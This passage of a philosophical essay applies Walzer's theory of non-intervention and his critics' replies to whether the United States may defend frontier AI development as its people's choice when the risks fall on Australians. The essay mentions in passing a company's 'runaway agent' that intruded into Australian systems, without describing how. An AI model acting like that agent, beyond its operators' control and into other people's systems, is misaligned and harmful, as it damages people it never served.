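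One reason is that foreigners know too little about another country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge. Another is that acting on even a correct judgement would take the decision away from the people it belongs to. In Nicaragua the Sandinista rebels lost a campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in September 1978 and won the following summer. Between the two, they had to find allies and make fairly explicit promises about the regime they would set up. Walzer thinks a foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short and shaped the new government itself.

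Walzer also imagines a nonviolent intervention. A revolution in Algeria has produced a repressive religious dictatorship, and Sweden has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. He much prefers social democracy but is certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical.

He does not claim that the Algerian regime is legitimate in every sense. Its own citizens may judge it illegitimate and rebel, and foreigners may argue that they are right but may not invade. The presumption no longer holds when a distinct people is fighting to break away, when another foreign power has already intervened in a civil war, or when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people.

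### The critics

David Luban, a legal philosopher, argued in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) that states owe non-intervention only to legitimate states, because the rights of states derive from human rights. He also held that there can be clear evidence that a state lacks its members' consent, which would weaken Walzer's argument that foreigners know too little to judge. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, his reply to Walzer's essay, Luban added that the idea of a unified nation glosses over class conflict, violence and repression.

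Gerald Doppelt asked why the outcome of a civil war should count as self-determination if it reflects only which side was stronger. Walzer answered that soldiers and police officers come from families and villages, and will not fight for long for a regime without some social support. That seems too optimistic when one side has inherited the weapons. Jeff McMahan's *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996) gives the example of the Serbs in Bosnia, a minority whose access to the stores of the Yugoslav territorial army made them far stronger than their numbers would suggest.

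Charles Beitz called it an "evident falsity" to treat states in an interdependent world as relatively self-enclosed arenas of politics. Walzer replied that Cuba and Iran had recently shown how much a country's fate depends on its own politics. Both may be right, since a country can run its own affairs and still be unable to control what reaches it from abroad, as Australia found with its health database. Decades later, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), Beitz also objected that Walzer's "fit" is ambiguous. It is sometimes what outsiders must presume, sometimes the test of legitimacy, and sometimes a fact that can hold even for an illegitimate state.

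Walzer's caution holds up well for invasions, which kill people and can go badly wrong even when the invaders have judged the regime correctly. His critics have the stronger argument about evidence. *Sovereignty, Self-Determination, and Human Rights from Walzer to the Responsibility to Protect* describes their alternative as grounding sovereignty in individual rights and democratic self-determination. On that view, a government that wants other countries to respect a national choice must expect questions about whether its people made it.

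### What the presumption does for the authorship premise

Walzer says that foreign officials must act *as if* another state were legitimate, by which he means that they must not make war on it. But a rule about how foreigners should act cannot make it true that the people chose, so it gives limited support to someone defending American AI development as the people's own choice.

Walzer doesn't think peoples choose in the way the sovereignty defence needs, either. He writes that no single set of people ever freely chooses its institutions from the full range of alternatives. The imaginary Algerian regime belongs to Algerians because it has roots in their history and religion, and he readily admits that they did not freely choose it. One could say something similar about American private enterprise, but only by giving up the claim that Americans decided on frontier AI.

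A minister who presumed that Trump spoke for Americans would also have to accept that the White House accord was made on their behalf. The accord would support only the narrower claim that Americans left AI safety to the companies.

The presumption would favour China more than the United States, a result that American officials who use the sovereignty defence might not welcome. China's government has adopted an explicit national plan for AI, and Walzer extends the presumption to undemocratic states. A foreign minister who followed Walzer strictly would have a clearer statement of the Chinese people's choice than of the American people's, although Chinese citizens have much less say in what their government does.

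### Measures short of war

Walzer's theory is about military intervention. In a footnote he says he does not mean to rule out every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, though he opposes foreigners determining a country's constitutional arrangements. McMahan suspects that the focus on military intervention explains some of the theory's appeal. An invasion does so much harm that perhaps only an atrocity could justify it, but that does not show that self-determination protects everything short of atrocity.

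Criticism is the easiest measure to defend. Walzer says that even foreign officials are free to argue about consent, freedom and participation in another country. The minister may therefore tell Americans that nobody asked them about frontier AI. They may find this patronising, but hearing it takes away none of their power to decide.

A request for a treaty also leaves the decision with Americans. A treaty of this kind binds the United States only if the president ratifies it, normally after two-thirds of the senators present have agreed. Their agreement would be the country's most explicit decision about frontier AI so far. A threat of force by Australia and its allies would be different, and a treaty obtained that way would be invalid under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

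Trade measures are harder to judge, because a country can use them either to protect itself or to make another country change its laws. If Australia kept GPT-6 Astra out of its hospitals until its inspectors had tested the model, it would be regulating Australian hospitals. If it put a tariff on American machinery until Congress required licences for training runs, it would be trying to change American law. McMahan defines intervention as coercion, compulsion or manipulation, with or without weapons, meant to change another state's policies, so such a tariff would count if it were heavy enough to be coercive.

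The United States has used this kind of pressure itself. A 1989 law restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization, whose appeal judges found in 1998 that Washington had applied the law unfairly but accepted a revised version in 2001. The judges gave weight to the fact that the turtles migrate through American waters. Whether Malaysians had chosen their own fishing methods was not at issue. Australia could defend a proportionate trade measure on AI by pointing to the exposure of its own computer systems, though it could hardly win a trade war with the United States.

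A claim for compensation interferes least of all with a people's choice. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Canada did not have to show that Soviet citizens had been left out of the decision, and their approval would not have reduced what the Soviet Union owed. The Soviet Union went on launching satellites of the same type. But Canada had a treaty that made the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, and Australia has no such treaty for AI.

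### Whether companies get the presumption

For Walzer, a state is the union of a people and its government, and his presumption is about the fit between those two, not between a people and a company. Australian police may not search OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, but that protection comes from American territorial sovereignty, which protects a San Francisco bakery equally.

The argument that outsiders know too little to judge is also weaker here. Walzer points out that the revolution against the Shah of Iran took people by surprise, which is a good reason to be cautious about judging what another people will put up with. But outsiders can find out that Americans have not voted on GPT-6 Astra without knowing American history well. Australians can read OpenAI's account of the September incident as easily as voters in Ohio can, and neither group can see what the company has not disclosed.

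Walzer would rightly warn the minister against treating an opinion poll as the decision of the American people. But the minister doesn't need the poll, because Washington cites a national choice in its defence and so should be able to say when the nation made it.

McMahan gives outsiders another reason to be careful about whom a state represents. A state may act as the agent of only some of its citizens, and then only those citizens govern themselves through it. Whether this describes an American administration that works closely with AI companies is mainly for Americans to argue about. A foreigner can leave the question open and still decline to treat the companies' plans as the will of 340 million people.

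### When the defence fails

Even if Washington stopped claiming that Americans chose, the minister would still have proved nothing about the database. Someone who disproves a man's alibi still has to show that he dented the car. Australia would have to show what OpenAI's model did, that somebody breached a duty, and who should repair the damage. Washington could still argue that the company took reasonable precautions, that no rule of international law applied, or that the risk was small and Australians gain from AI too.

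Australia would not gain any authority over American AI policy either. Outsiders must leave a decision to a people because it is theirs to make, and it remains theirs even when they have not made it. If several governments sabotaged American data centres to enforce a pause, they would wrong Americans even though most Americans think AI is developing too fast. McMahan quotes an opponent of the Haitian dictator François Duvalier in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*. The man says he might fight for "Papa Doc" if the American Marines came, because "At least he's Haitian." An American who distrusts OpenAI may likewise side with the company against an Australian regulator.

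McMahan does not count action to stop one state's aggression against another as intervention, so respect for self-determination is compatible with defence. A company's runaway agent is not aggression by the United States, so this exception would hardly justify an attack on servers in California. But Australia can remove the agent from Australian systems, cut the connections it used and prosecute anyone in Australia who helped it, without overriding an American decision.

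### Where citizens and outsiders agree

The Australian minister and an Ohio voter share some complaints. Neither had a vote on GPT-6 Astra, and both could suffer if something goes wrong. Compulsory incident reports and independent inspection would help both.

The voter and the minister object to somewhat different things, though. The voter objects that her institutions let a few companies decide for her, and a proper vote in Congress would answer her even if her side lost. Even regular votes in Congress would not by themselves answer the minister, who objects that Americans are exposing Australians to danger. McMahan remarks that Americans and Australians share a commitment to democratic institutions, but that this doesn't mean they should be self-determining together. Shared worries about AI don't make them one people either.

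Each can still help the other. Australian investigators could publish what they learned from the intrusion or testify before Congress. Rafanelli, who writes about climate activism across borders, argues that some foreign influence is permissible even when it targets ordinary injustices rather than atrocities. But McMahan counts covertly bribing officials, or planting agents who dictate what newspapers print, as intervention, even though it coerces nobody. American law also forbids foreign nationals to spend money on candidates for office, so a foreign government could not lawfully join the contest between the AI industry's super PACs.

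### A 90% vote for a risk abroad

Now suppose that Americans do choose, in a national vote that meets all seven conditions for an endorsement. The question is whether companies may train and release models up to a stated level of ability for three years. The ballot paper includes independent inspectors' estimate that allowing this would carry a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people outside the United States. Of 150 million voters, 90% say yes.

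The authorship premise now holds. The minister can no longer say that nobody asked Americans, and even Luban could hardly find clear evidence that they did not consent. But the vote establishes only who made the decision, and does not affect the scope premise, that Americans may make it alone.

Suppose a policy is worth $500 billion to Americans but carries a 1% chance of a million deaths abroad. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, or $100 billion if each life counts as $10 million, a little less than American agencies use when they assess regulations. Americans would gain more than foreigners lose, but that doesn't help the foreigners unless they are compensated. Americans could pay them $100 billion for bearing the risk and still be $400 billion better off. If the voters refused to pay, part of their gain would come at the expense of other people's safety. Paying would be fairer, although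 nobody would have asked the foreigners whether they accepted the risk for that sum.

A defender can reply that every country exposes others to danger. American airliners may crash in foreign cities, and American tourists carry influenza. If a people could not decide any matter that put foreigners at risk, it could decide almost nothing. The defender can add that the risk to each foreigner is tiny. A 1% chance of one million deaths among about 8 billion people gives each person roughly a one in 800,000 chance of being killed over three years, far below the ordinary risk of dying on the road.

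These points show that the scope premise doesn't fail just because a risk crosses a border. But if the catastrophe happened, a million people would die together, and a government has to plan for that as well as for each citizen's own risk. The yearly chance of the catastrophe would be about one in 300. American nuclear regulators use one in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core, which would usually harm far fewer people. The argument from tiny individual risks would also fail if the catastrophe threatened everyone, because each person's chance of dying would then be one in a hundred.

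McMahan compares a people with a person. A person's right to run her own life mainly covers choices that affect herself, and the rights of others limit it. He thinks a people's right is limited in the same way, and that nearly everyone accepts this when the victims are citizens of another state. Nozick's four suitors are a poor comparison because a rejected suitor loses only something he had no right to and can look for someone else to marry, whereas foreigners can't opt out of a catastrophe. It remains unclear how much risk violates a right, and how much poorer Americans would have to become to avoid it. A 90% majority cannot answer either question on behalf of the people at risk.

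The vote does make Americans more responsible for what follows. Before it, a citizen could truthfully tell the victims that nobody had asked her, but afterwards most voters would have read an estimate of the danger and accepted it. A company's accident would still not be an act of the American state, but the state could no longer claim that it didn't know about the risk. Albania lost the *Corfu Channel* case largely because the judges concluded that it must have known about the mines. Outsiders could therefore use the vote as evidence for a claim against the United States, even if a defender had offered it as an answer to them.

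### People who voted no or could not vote

Like the outvoted workers in Miller's factory, the fifteen million people who voted against the law would share the cost of the damage, so their taxes would help pay any compensation. They would not share the blame equally, and a woman who had campaigned against the law could reasonably tell the victims so. She would also keep whatever rights no majority may vote away. If the inspectors had found a similar danger inside the United States, it would be hard to tell her that losing the vote obliged her to accept it as bad luck.

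More than 70 million Americans are under 18 and could not vote. Parents often accept risks for their children, and a child could gain more than anyone from new medicines because she has longer to live with them. But American rules for medical research generally let parents enrol a healthy child in a study with no direct benefit to her only if the risk is minimal. Because of the three-year limit, a child who was 15 at the first vote could take part in the next, but a three-year-old would have to wait through four renewals.

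Unborn people can't take part in any renewal until they grow up, and a catastrophe might come first. Walzer says that a political community rests on a contract among "the living, the dead, and those who are yet to be born", and adds that it is hard to imagine the assembly that ratified it. A defender who relies on his idea of a historic community therefore cannot treat the voters in one election as the whole community.

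It is hard to say exactly what future people could complain about. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies also affect who will be born. A woman living in a damaged country in 2100 might not have existed if Americans had voted no, so it is odd to say that the vote made her worse off. Parfit still thought such a choice could be wrong, and most people would agree that a generation may not ruin a country, even if its later inhabitants would otherwise have been different people. The practical safeguard is to avoid permissions that later voters can't take back. That protects future Americans better than future Australians, who would have no vote on renewing the permission either.
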